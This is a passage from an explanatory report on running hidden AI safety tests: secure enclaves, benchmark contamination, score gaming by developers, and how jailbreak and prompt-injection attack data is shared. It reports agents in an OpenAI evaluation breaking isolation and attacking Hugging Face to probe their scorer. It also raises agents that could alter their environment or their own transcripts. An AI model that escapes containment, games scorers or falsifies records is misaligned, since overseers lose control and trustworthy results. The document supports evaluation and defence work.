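A sealed environment, or secure enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's operator cannot look into. The evaluator sends in the prompts and the owner sends in the model, and the test runs inside. Trask and colleagues explain how five parts of the design fit together.

The first is encrypted memory. The chip generates a new key whenever the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. An operator who examined the memory or the disk would find nothing readable.

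Encryption doesn't protect the prompts if the software inside the enclave sends them to someone. The enclave therefore also produces a measurement, a signed record of the software it is running. The record consists of hashes, which are short fingerprints of files. Changing even one character in a file changes its hash. Each layer of software, starting with the firmware, hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip signs the results with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for each chip, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

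A fingerprint shows which file is running but not what the file does. Reproducible builds address this by ensuring that anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file, and so the same hash. An evaluator can compile the code itself or rely on someone else who has. If an operator substituted different software, one honest person could reveal it by compiling the code and publishing the mismatch. Outsiders cannot rebuild the lowest layers, which are the chip maker's closed code, but these are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter them to spy on one evaluator.

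The evaluator verifies all this before it sends any data. It gives the enclave a random number to include in the signed record, which stops anyone from replaying an old record. The record also contains a public key that the enclave created when it started. The evaluator ties its encrypted connection to that key, so it knows it is sending the prompts to the enclave it has just checked.

These steps protect one customer from a cloud company. A hidden test has two parties who also need protection from each other, so both must approve the code. In a standard example, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both numbers, outputs who is richer and deletes everything. Each enters a balance only after checking that the enclave is running that program.

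A model test is harder because the code contains secrets. The owner does not want to show how its model runs, and the evaluator may not want to show how it grades. Trask and colleagues' solution lets each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, and a program checks that the hidden parts use no others, so an evaluator can approve code it cannot read. The test starts only after both sides have agreed.

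The two sides also decide beforehand who will receive the results. A model's answer often repeats much of the question, so an owner who received the full answers could reconstruct many of the prompts.

### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined's 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2 and five rows of public data, and mainly showed how long the approvals take. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the other 96% writing and approving the computation.

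The 2026 split-custody pilot was the first in which both sides had real secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with reserve prompts that no model had processed before. The prompts covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, hate speech, violent crime, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 AI processor in Google's cloud. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and evaluated them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model in a separate run.

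The pilot demonstrated a way to run a test, but the public has learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is. Nobody has published a safety score from either run, and Trask and colleagues do not say how many prompts they used. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, and took no payment. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google's.

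If the prompts stayed hidden from Google, the main benefit is that AVERI can reuse them, although Google may be able to infer something about them from AVERI's report.

### What the pilot could not guarantee

Trask and colleagues, who all belong to organisations that took part, acknowledge three shortcomings. Google's engineers did not have time to rebuild Gemini's software entirely from public components, so some proprietary code remained that nobody could inspect or check against the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The operating system's source code is public, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished files exactly because Google builds them with private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the record of what the enclave was running.

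The last point weakens the guarantee most. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker do not collude against them. In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave, so AVERI had to rely partly on the company it was hiding the prompts from. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because it ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA, which verified the enclave, were not parties to the test.

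The pilot was still a clear improvement on relying on a contract. Google would probably have had to deliberately subvert its own security product to read the prompts, whereas an ordinary interface can expose them through one forgotten log. An accidental leak was possible because of the uninspected code, but it was much less likely. A stricter trial would use another company's cloud and an independent verifier.

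Hardware can also fail. Researchers have broken earlier generations of secure chips, for example by inducing faults or by observing side effects of a computation, such as its timing. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, an attacker could forge its signature, and the evaluator would be unable to detect the forgery.

Even with a perfect seal, the sealed model may not be the one customers use. An owner could load a more cautious version, or leave out the filters its product uses. To check, an evaluator could ask the sealed model and the public service a few hundred harmless questions, with random variation switched off, and compare the answers. Small technical differences would change some answers even if the models were the same, but frequent disagreement would be a reason to ask what the owner had loaded.

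Secrecy also doesn't show that the test measures the right thing. AILuminate's prompts are single messages, and encrypting them doesn't change that. Grading is another weak point. MLCommons cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that disagreement among graders over individual items accounts for 44% to 61% of the variation in safety measurements, depending on the type of grader. Keeping the prompts secret doesn't reduce this disagreement, and it means fewer people can notice a badly graded response.

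### The cost is mostly in people's time

Trask and colleagues put the extra processing at under 5%, a figure taken from measurements that NVIDIA published in 2023, not from the pilot. They consider legal agreements and code review the main burden.

The security company NCC Group (2025) reviewed another Google system, Private AI Compute, which processes users' data in a sealed environment. The review gives some idea of how much work a careful inspection takes. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on it, including 15 on a public summary, and they did not review the underlying AMD chip platform. An evaluator that needed a separate review of this size for each of five developers would have to pay for 500 person-days of work before it could start testing.

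Evaluators would avoid much of this work if they shared reviews of the common software, since a reproducible build needs checking only once per version. Trask and colleagues hope that verification will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock icon in a web browser. New laws may give developers a reason to help. MINT Research reports that from 2028 Illinois will require developers of leading models to commission independent audits if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The law does not require the use of an enclave for these audits.

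Until the process becomes routine, sealed tests make the most sense where a leak would do the most harm. Isaac and colleagues mention cybersecurity and tests by government bodies. A government institute with classified prompts may have no other lawful way to run them on a private company's model. For ordinary harmful requests, which MLCommons can replace from its reserves, a no-logging contract may be enough.

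### Hiding prompts without trusted chips

Some cryptographic methods rely on mathematics instead of secure hardware. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several that OpenMined has built into its software. OpenMined notes that such methods have held promise for this kind of collaboration for decades.

With homomorphic encryption, the evaluator would encrypt its prompts and send them to the owner, who would run the model on them without decrypting them. The answers would be encrypted too, and only the evaluator could read them. With secure multi-party computation, the evaluator would split its prompts and the owner would split the model's weights into random-looking pieces, which they would spread over several computers. No single computer would have enough pieces to reconstruct a prompt or the weights. The computers would then run the model together by exchanging messages.

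Both methods have so far been far too slow for large models. Encryption turns one step of arithmetic into many, and the computers in a multi-party computation have to communicate constantly. Suppose the responses to 12,000 prompts total 3.6 million tokens. At 100 tokens a second, an ordinary run takes ten hours. If encryption slowed the model to one token a minute, the run would take nearly seven years on the same equipment.

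An owner could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the weights. This would prevent the owner from substituting a safer model, but it would not by itself hide the prompts.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test items in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a model processes a question, it converts the words into lists of numbers and uses those numbers to write its answer, but training requires the words themselves. A test maker could therefore release only the numbers, which would let a developer run the test but not train on the questions.

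This is still a proposal. The numbers are specific to one model, so test makers would need a reliable way to translate them for other models. The idea also suits mathematics questions better than safety tests. A product's input filter checks words, so encoded prompts would bypass it and the evaluator could not test the complete product. The owner would also see the model's answers, and the subject of a harmful request is usually clear from the answer.

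### Testing very large models and agents

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is small by current standards and fitted on one processor, but the largest models need many. At one byte per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 H100s with no room left for the computation. The processors would be in several machines, and the links between them would also need encryption. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of even encrypted traffic could reveal something about a model's design.

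Sealed computing is no longer limited to one processor. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on an open model with about 744 billion weights. The test ran in a sealed environment on eight NVIDIA H200s. McCann-Sayles and Verma both work for Tinfoil, which supplied the environment. They put the normal slowdown from sealing at 5% to 7%, close to NVIDIA's figure.

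The slowdown rose to between 33% and 38% when Pour Demain used tools that record what happens inside the model. These tools force the main processor to send instructions to the AI processors one at a time instead of in a batch, and the enclave has to encrypt each exchange. Both the sealed and unsealed runs used the tools, so these percentages leave out the slowdown from the tools themselves. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the tools, and 2.168 seconds with both the tools and the seal, which is nearly five times the normal time. An evaluator who only wants to read the model's responses can skip the tools and avoid this extra slowdown.

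Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a sealed service for AI requests that Apple and Google designed to operate worldwide. According to Google Cloud, it uses NVIDIA's newer Blackwell processors. Large companies can evidently seal big systems when they have a commercial reason to. But this service protects users from the companies that run it. It does not require an evaluator and a model's owner to approve each other's secret code.

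Agents are harder to test this way because they act on the world outside the model. An agent that searches the web during a sealed test could reveal the test in its search terms, so the evaluator would have to build copies of the websites, inboxes and files that the agent needs and put them inside the enclave. Any program that attacks the agent and adapts to its responses would also have to run inside the enclave, and it may need its own processors. All of this adds code for the owner to approve, and a capable agent may notice that its surroundings are artificial.

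Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could help contain such agents. They suggest that if a model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the fingerprint would no longer match and the enclave would shut down. But the measurements they describe record the software as it loads, and they acknowledge that someone with access could change the code afterwards. The enclave would have to keep checking its software during the test to catch an agent that altered its environment partway through.

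## How hidden prompts and their content leak back to developers

A sealed environment stops a developer from reading the prompts while a test runs, but related material can still reach the system by other routes and inflate its score, even if nobody at the developer has read the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts these routes into five types and argues that keeping a test private closes only one of them.

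### Five types of contamination

Angulo and colleagues count information as contamination if it lets a system reach a score without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. They classify it by whether the system gets it through training or during the test, and if through training, also by what it is about.

| Type | What reaches the system | Example from a safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in its own words or reworded | A hidden request for help with tax fraud turns up in the developer's refusal training |
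| Derivative | The source of the item | A writer bases a hidden request on a published court case, and the developer's staff write training examples from the same case |
| Temporal | A later event that settles the answer | A test asks whether a model can find an unknown software flaw, and the flaw becomes public before the next model finishes training |
| Distributional | The pattern that the items share | The hidden requests are new but follow a template that appears thousands of times in the training data |
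| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the answer key in a folder it can open |

Contamination can make a system look more dangerous as well as safer. In the software example, the newer model looks more dangerous than it is because it recalls the flaw instead of discovering it.

Secrecy mainly prevents direct contamination. Hiding a request does not remove a related court case that is already online, or stop a supplier from selling similar prompts for training. Secrecy also prevents some acquired contamination, because an agent that searches the web cannot find a test that was never posted there.

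Keeping a test set secret does not fully prevent it from leaking directly to the developer, because an ordinary interface gives the developer a copy of every prompt. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

For a chatbot test like AILuminate, derivative and distributional contamination are probably the main worries after direct leaks. Few of its prompts depend on later events, and a chatbot without tools can't look up answers.

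Distributional contamination is hard to tell apart from successful training, because a developer who trains a model on many fraud requests wants it to refuse new ones. Angulo and colleagues suggest that the evaluator decide before scoring how to change items while preserving what they test, then compare scores on the original and changed items. For a refusal test, that could mean rewording each request while keeping its intent. A gap larger than chance would explain would be evidence that the model had learned the pattern of the requests rather than what makes them harmful.

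The five types work better as a checklist for an evaluator than as labels for other people's reports. Two outside coders applied them, along with three other reporting criteria, to 41 documents, such as system cards and benchmark papers. Their agreement did not exceed a kappa of 0.35 on any criterion, although one coder who repeated some of the work matched their own earlier coding with a kappa of 0.84. Agreement between the coders was low partly because the documents disclose so little, but the coders also disagreed about when acquired contamination was possible. None of the 38 documents in the final count addressed all five types.

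### Copies that a text search misses

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, distinguish leaks of a question alone from leaks of a question with its answer. This distinction matters in mathematics, where the answer takes work to find, but hardly matters in a refusal test, because the developer already knows the model should refuse. A leak of the request alone, even reworded, is therefore enough to compromise a refusal test.

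Angulo and colleagues count a paraphrased test item as direct contamination because hiding the original would have prevented it. Paraphrases get past filters that look for matching runs of words. In a 2023 experiment they cite, Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items, and its scores rose to GPT-4's level.

A leak can also pass through another developer's model. Suppose developer A keeps a hidden test's prompts and trains on them. Developer B then uses A's model to write 50,000 refusal examples, some of which closely resemble those prompts. B could truthfully declare that it never received the test. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that even benchmarks with restricted access can spread this way and through datasets that combine material from many sources.

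Hidden prompts can also leak through published examples. Evaluators often print a few prompts so that readers can see what a test is like, and other people copy them into new datasets. If the examples come from the hidden set, they also expose any close variants still in the set. For example, if a hidden set consists of families of five variants and the evaluator publishes a random tenth of the prompts, about 41% of the families will have at least one published member. It would be safer to write separate examples from templates that the hidden set doesn't use.

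### Training on the practice prompts

Practice prompts cause the same problem on a larger scale when they come from the same pool as the hidden ones, as AILuminate's do. MLCommons advises against training on them, but its FAQ describes the offline practice test as a tool for "iterative in-house alignment". A developer could reasonably take this as permission to adjust a model, rerun the test and keep whatever lowers the violation rate, which fits the model to the practice prompts more slowly than training on them would.

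The official score can then improve without any breach. Suppose a system violates the standard on 5% of unfamiliar prompts, and half of the official prompts share a template with a practice prompt. After its developer trains it on the practice set, it fails on 0.2% of the practice prompts, 1% of the related official prompts and 4.5% of the rest. Its official violation rate is

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 4.5% = 2.75%

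With a reference score of 2.0%, the system moves from Fair to Good. On prompts from an unrelated supplier, its rate would be 4.5%, which is still Fair. Anyone who compared the practice and official scores would notice the gap, but the developer publishes only the official grade.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) measured a similar effect on the voting site Chatbot Arena. They trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the arena. As that share went from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a separate test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

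Some of this gain may reflect real improvement, because arena prompts come from people using chatbots. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. But the experiment shows that a developer without access to the test can double a score using data from the same source.

### How much exposure inflates a score

In 2024, Xu and colleagues checked 31 models for signs of leakage from two public mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. They compared how well each model predicted the original text and versions that ChatGPT had reworded. A model that has memorised a question should predict the original noticeably better.

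They concluded that about half of the models had probably trained on benchmark data, mostly the training portions, which developers are allowed to use, rather than the test questions. Training on those portions still makes comparisons between models unfair, much as training on AILuminate's practice set would.

The evidence about the test questions was weaker. Xu and colleagues had models continue each text from five random points. One small model, Qwen-1.8B, continued the text perfectly from all five points for 223 GSM8K training examples and 67 MATH training examples, but for only 25 MATH test examples. The check also worked poorly on Aquila2-34B, probably because its training data contained the questions in another format. Its developers had accidentally exposed it to the whole GSM8K test set. All these models are now old, so the figure of one half is mainly of historical interest.

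In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH's 5,000 test problems. With ten copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as uncontaminated ones. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum.

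Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, even though they also trained on more text, which diluted the copies. A hundred copies made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text but only 2% of the largest model's. These models are tiny by current standards, but Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which contamination inflated scores about 2.5 times as much at eight billion parameters as at one billion.

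The gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment came entirely from memorisation. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model they report scored 0.04% or less. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that training on reworded items raised scores on the originals. Yang's model was nearly 40 times as large as Schaeffer's largest, and larger models may be better at recognising a reworded problem.

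Further training on fresh text weakened the effect, so the impact of a leak depends partly on the leaked items' share of the training data. Suppose 12,000 hidden prompts contain 600,000 tokens. They would make up about 0.000006% of the tokens in a ten-trillion-token general training set, but 12% of the examples in a set of 100,000 refusal examples. A leak into safety training is therefore a much greater concern than a stray copy on the web.

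Most measurements of this kind concern capability tests. Refusals may be easier to memorise than mathematics, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request and give a short refusal, rather than reproduce a whole solution token by token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that models reproduced short memorised answers more reliably than long ones. With 316 copies, adding randomness to the largest model's output cut its accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. There seems to be no comparable experiment on refusals.

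The evidence from safety tools is harder to interpret. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a filter with a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 harmful and harmless requests. An F1 of zero means the filter caught none of the harmful requests. The paper treats the drop as evidence of memorisation. But the filter is designed to detect prompt injections, and JBB-Behaviors consists mainly of plain requests, so the filter may have failed because it was tested on the wrong task. The gaps Young found between public and new prompts have a similar weakness as evidence.

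### Picking the luckiest of 27 variants

Developers see the scores even if they never see the prompts. Talwar notes that a hidden set can leak through repeated measurement alone, and the simplest way to exploit this is to test many versions of a model and publish the best result.

The best-known case is Meta, which tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues identified them from a sample of the arena's contests between January and March 2025, and found 16 more on the arena's leaderboard for image tasks. They also submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a developer allowed to discard the lower score would have gained four places.

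It's less clear how much a developer gains from many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated this, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. A summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, while the main text reports about 50 points from 20 variants.

The effect is easy to calculate for a safety test. Suppose 27 variants are equally safe, each with a true violation rate of 1%, and each takes a test of 500 prompts. We would expect five violations from each. The probability that a particular variant has no more than one is

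0.99<sup>500</sup> + 500 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>499</sup> ≈ 0.04

The probability that at least one of the 27 does this well is

1 − (1 − 0.04)<sup>27</sup> ≈ 0.67

The developer has about a two-thirds chance of being able to report a violation rate of 0.2% or less, at most a fifth of the true rate. This assumes that the variants fail independently, but closely related models tend to fail on the same prompts, which makes it less likely that one gets such a low rate by luck.

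A larger test also helps. With 12,000 prompts, the best of the 27 would typically show a rate of about 0.8%. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. That limit would cut the two-thirds chance in the example to about 11%. Alternatively, the evaluator could retest the winner on 500 new prompts and again expect five violations.

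### The Ladder

A developer can learn more by using each score to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) illustrates this with a competition in which entrants guess hidden yes-or-no labels. An entrant submits many sets of random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. With 4,000 labels and 400 random submissions, the combined entry would appear to have an error rate of about 43% instead of 50%, although the entrant has learned nothing that helps with new cases. If the leaderboard reports every score precisely, the gap between the apparent and true error rates can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items.

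Blum and Hardt's remedy is to show a new score only when it is clearly better than the previous best. Let R<sub>t</sub> be the score displayed after submission t, r<sub>t</sub> the error rate that the submission actually gets on the hidden set, and η (eta) a fixed step. The rule is:

- If r<sub>t</sub> < R<sub>t−1</sub> − η, then R<sub>t</sub> is r<sub>t</sub> rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
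- Otherwise, R<sub>t</sub> = R<sub>t−1</sub>.

Suppose the step is 0.5 percentage points and the displayed violation rate is 3.0%. If a new version gets 2.7%, the display stays at 3.0%, so the developer doesn't learn that it did slightly better. A version that gets 2.3% changes the display to 2.5%, and the next change requires a rate below 2.0%. Because the display can improve only a limited number of times, it reveals little about the hidden set, however many versions the developer submits.

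Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the displayed score will very probably stay close to the true error rate of the best version so far. The largest gap is at most a constant times

(log(kn) / n)<sup>1/3</sup>

This bound grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than √(k/n) does, but it is a worst-case guarantee and is too loose for the low violation rates of modern chatbots. With 27 submissions and 12,000 prompts, the formula gives about 0.10, or ten percentage points, before multiplying by the constant.

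The Ladder also has a version that needs no fixed step. It accepts a new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of prompts and s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the new version's results and the previous best's. This is more practical, but it would still display the lucky result in the example with 27 variants. If the first variant had five violations in 500 prompts and a later one had only one, the later variant's rate would be 0.8 percentage points lower, while the required improvement would be about half a point.

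No rule for displaying scores can fully solve this problem. Blum and Hardt prove that an error on the order of √(log k / n) is unavoidable, even if the developer fixes all the versions in advance. The Ladder helps against long periods of tuning, but when a developer chooses among finished variants, the remedy is to publish every score or use fresh prompts.

A developer could also weaken the Ladder by submitting under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. In a safety test, submitting through subsidiaries or as unnamed test versions could have the same effect.

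Score leakage has often done less harm in practice than it could in theory. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition, the rankings barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. Talwar cites work by Recht and colleagues on image recognition, in which models did worse on new test images than on long-used public ones but mostly kept their order. These findings are more reassuring for someone comparing the safety of different systems than for someone who needs to know how often a system fails.

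### The reusable holdout

Another method uses the practice set to protect the hidden one. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) calls it Thresholdout. The evaluator sets a threshold and a budget, then scores each new version on both sets:

- If the two scores differ by less than the threshold, the developer receives only the practice score.
- If they differ by more, the developer receives the hidden score with some random noise added, and the evaluator deducts one from the budget.

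The evaluator also adds noise to the threshold, so the developer cannot work out its exact value. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops giving answers from the hidden set.

Suppose the threshold is one percentage point. If a system has violation rates of 2.0% on the practice set and 2.2% on the hidden set, its developer gets back 2.0%, which they could have found without the hidden set. The system that trained on practice prompts in the earlier example had rates of 0.2% and 2.75%, so its developer might get back 2.9%. Developers therefore learn something from the hidden set only when the practice score has become misleading.

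The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen margin of the true value, however the developer used earlier answers to choose its next version. The hidden set must be large enough for this to hold. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions, but it grows faster with the number of times the two scores disagree, so the method needs a budget for disagreements.

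Thresholdout suits AILuminate's design unusually well because it assumes that the practice and hidden sets are random samples from the same population. It also assumes that each item is drawn independently, which would be false if items shared templates. The developer in the example would learn that its rate was nearer 2.75% than 0.2%, but not that it was 4.5% on prompts from elsewhere. Neither Thresholdout nor the Ladder protects against a developer who has kept the prompts, and no hidden safety test appears to have adopted either method.

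### Agents that look for the test

An agent with tools can obtain test material during the test. Angulo and colleagues distinguish answers left inside the test environment, answers available on the web, and answers that an agent can reach only by breaking out of its environment. Cleaning the environment removes the first kind and cutting off internet access blocks the second, but neither stops an agent that can break out.

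In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI had first described it as an attempt to get the test's solutions.

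An evaluator can keep answers away from an agent with better isolation, but needs a better scorer if the agent learns how to fool the existing one. One incident cannot show how often either problem occurs, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of its safeguards for the test.

Acquired contamination depends on what an agent did in a particular run, so the organisation that wrote the test cannot rule it out in advance. Angulo and colleagues want whoever publishes a score to state whether the agent had network access and whether anyone reviewed its transcript. They also want a separate record of monitoring done from outside the environment, because an agent that has broken out may have altered its own transcript.

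Test transcripts can also preserve what an agent finds. If the developer later trains a model on them, any prompts and answers they contain directly contaminate that model.

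## Telling developers what failed without giving away the test

A custodian sometimes has a good reason to give hidden prompts to a developer. A developer who learns only that a system failed 3% of a test can't do much about it, because fixing a weakness usually takes examples. Each example the developer receives stops being a clean test item, but withholding examples leaves people using a product with a flaw its developer doesn't know about.

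OpenAI's work with the UK AI Security Institute in 2025 involved full disclosure. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI repeatedly strengthened the safeguards and had the institute retest them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI also used a set of the institute's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and then to measure the improvement, so the measured improvement is weak evidence of how well the monitoring handles new jailbreaks. The institute's judgement is better evidence, because its testers kept looking for new attacks and found that these had to be more and more sophisticated.

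### From a single grade to the whole test

A custodian can choose how much to reveal:

| What the developer gets | What it can do | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | Learn that there is a problem | Almost nothing |
| Grade for each hazard | Find the subject of the problem | Almost nothing |
| Written description of the weakness | Write its own examples | Some novelty in the items described |
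| Newly written siblings of failed items | Reproduce the failure and train on it | Most of the value of the related items |
| A share of the failed items | Study the exact failures | Those items and their relatives |
| Every item, after retirement | Check the grading and train on everything | The whole set |

In AILuminate's official test, MLCommons reveals only the overall grade and the 12 hazard grades, with no log of the prompts a system failed. Each grade has five possible levels, so the 13 grades carry at most as much information as the answers to about 30 yes-or-no questions. A log would give 12,000 such answers, along with the text of the prompts. Grades still leak a little information about the test when a developer takes it repeatedly.

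A developer cannot tell from a Poor grade for hate whether its system fails on insults about religion, caste or something else. The practice set partly makes up for this, because the developer can see the result for each prompt in it. The practice set closely resembles the official one, so a system that fails on official prompts about caste will probably fail on similar practice prompts. The developer can then write its own training examples on that subject.

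A written description can be more specific, such as saying that a system often misses caste-based insults in Hindi. Dziemian and colleagues published brief descriptions of the five groups of reusable attacks in their arena, and kept them general to prevent misuse. A developer could write thousands of training examples from such a description. Training on them is the repair the evaluator wants if the description covers a kind of harm, but if it covers a template that many test items share, the system may only learn to recognise the template.

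Siblings let a developer reproduce a failure without seeing the hidden item, but they may still spoil that item as a test. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained an input filter on one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, plus about 1,000 machine-written variants of each. Averaged over three models, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. If both rates had started at 48%, they would have ended at about 0.2% and 3.2%. The models tested are old, but a custodian should assume that revealing one member of a family can spoil the rest.

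Releasing a full test once it is out of use lets outsiders check the grading. In a competition, though, the organiser may not control when the test becomes public. Gray Swan required participants in its 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge to keep their submissions private only until 30 days after the event, so participants have apparently been free since May 2025 to publish attacks that are part of Gray Swan's private benchmark.

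### Who gets the attacks from the 2026 arena

For the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Gray Swan reveals different amounts to different people:

| Recipient | What it receives | What stays hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Partner developer | All attack data on its own models and the open-weight models | Attacks on rivals' proprietary models |
| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The full competition data | Nothing |
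| Public | Scenarios, judging tools and 95 attacks on Qwen | All other attacks |
| Anyone whose request for a test Gray Swan accepts | Results on the full benchmark | The attacks, if the model runs where its owner cannot log them |

Dziemian (2026) explains in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that developers get some of the data to train their defences, and that withholding the rest keeps the benchmark useful for later tests. The two institutes can run the whole benchmark without Gray Swan.

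The withheld attacks are less independent of the shared ones than this suggests. The arena's family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked on nine of the 13 models. OpenAI receives the attacks on its own two models and on four open-weight ones, but not those on the other seven, so it must have data on at least two of the nine. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has data on at least three. Both companies can train on attacks from this family, and the withheld attacks on their rivals include close copies of those attacks. Developers that host their own models may also have logged the withheld attacks when Dziemian and colleagues reran the benchmark.

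Not sharing attacks on one developer's model with its rivals also leaves some users exposed. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 often worked on the other models too, but OpenAI does not automatically receive them. The institutes have them and could warn OpenAI. Dziemian calls the 95 attacks in the public release safe to publish because they don't compromise proprietary systems, but publishing them could still expose people who run agents on Qwen.

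Gray Swan can share attacks because it keeps collecting new ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists rounds of the arena in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August.

### Testing a repair on attacks the developer never received

In 2023, a commenter on an online forum suggested that organisers of a public red-teaming event withhold 10% of its data from AI companies and test the withheld jailbreaks later. The result would help show whether developers were fixing general weaknesses or only the attacks they had seen.

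Suppose a custodian has 1,000 attacks in 100 families of ten. It gives the developer 90 families and withholds ten. Before the repair, attacks in both groups succeed 20% of the time. Afterwards, the disclosed attacks succeed 2% of the time and the withheld ones 18%. The share of the improvement that carried over is

(20 − 18) / (20 − 2) ≈ 11%

so the repair barely generalised. The success rate over all 1,000 attacks would be 3.6%, which would make the repair look excellent.

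However, ten families is a small sample. With the correlation of 0.6 used earlier for related attacks, the 100 withheld attacks provide only as much information as about 16 independent ones, so the true rate behind the 18% could be anywhere from about 6% to 42%. This range is narrow enough to conclude that the withheld attacks still work more often than the disclosed ones, but too wide to show how much of the improvement carried over. Withholding half the families would narrow it to about 11% to 28%, but would give the developer fewer examples to learn from.

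The custodian must withhold whole families, because if it withheld a random 10% of single attacks, nearly all of them would share a family with disclosed ones. In the arena's family of 63, for example, a random split would withhold about six attacks and disclose 57. A safeguard that had only learned to recognise the 100 templates would then block both withheld and disclosed attacks, and both rates might fall to 2%. Even Peng and colleagues' modified attacks used the same six strategies as the training examples, so their 15-fold reduction does not show how the filter would handle an unrelated family.

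*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares the same safeguards under two families of automated attack and illustrates how much the family can matter. The safeguard that did best against the first family let through 3% of those attempts but 19% of attempts from the second, even though the second family tried a median of only 24 candidates per harmful request, against 720 for the first.

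Some defences generalise to attacks they were not trained on. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a system reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained it four times, leaving out a different attack family each time, and it caught at least 99.9% of attacks from the missing family with no false alarms. All four families had the same aim, which may have made the missing one easier to recognise. Still, a custodian should not assume that a repair will fail on withheld attacks.

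Running the withheld attacks through an ordinary interface before the repair would reveal them to the developer. The custodian can instead wait until the repair is finished and run the attacks on the old and new versions together. The developer has to keep the old version available for this, and the custodian will need other attack families to judge the next repair.

### What computer security can teach

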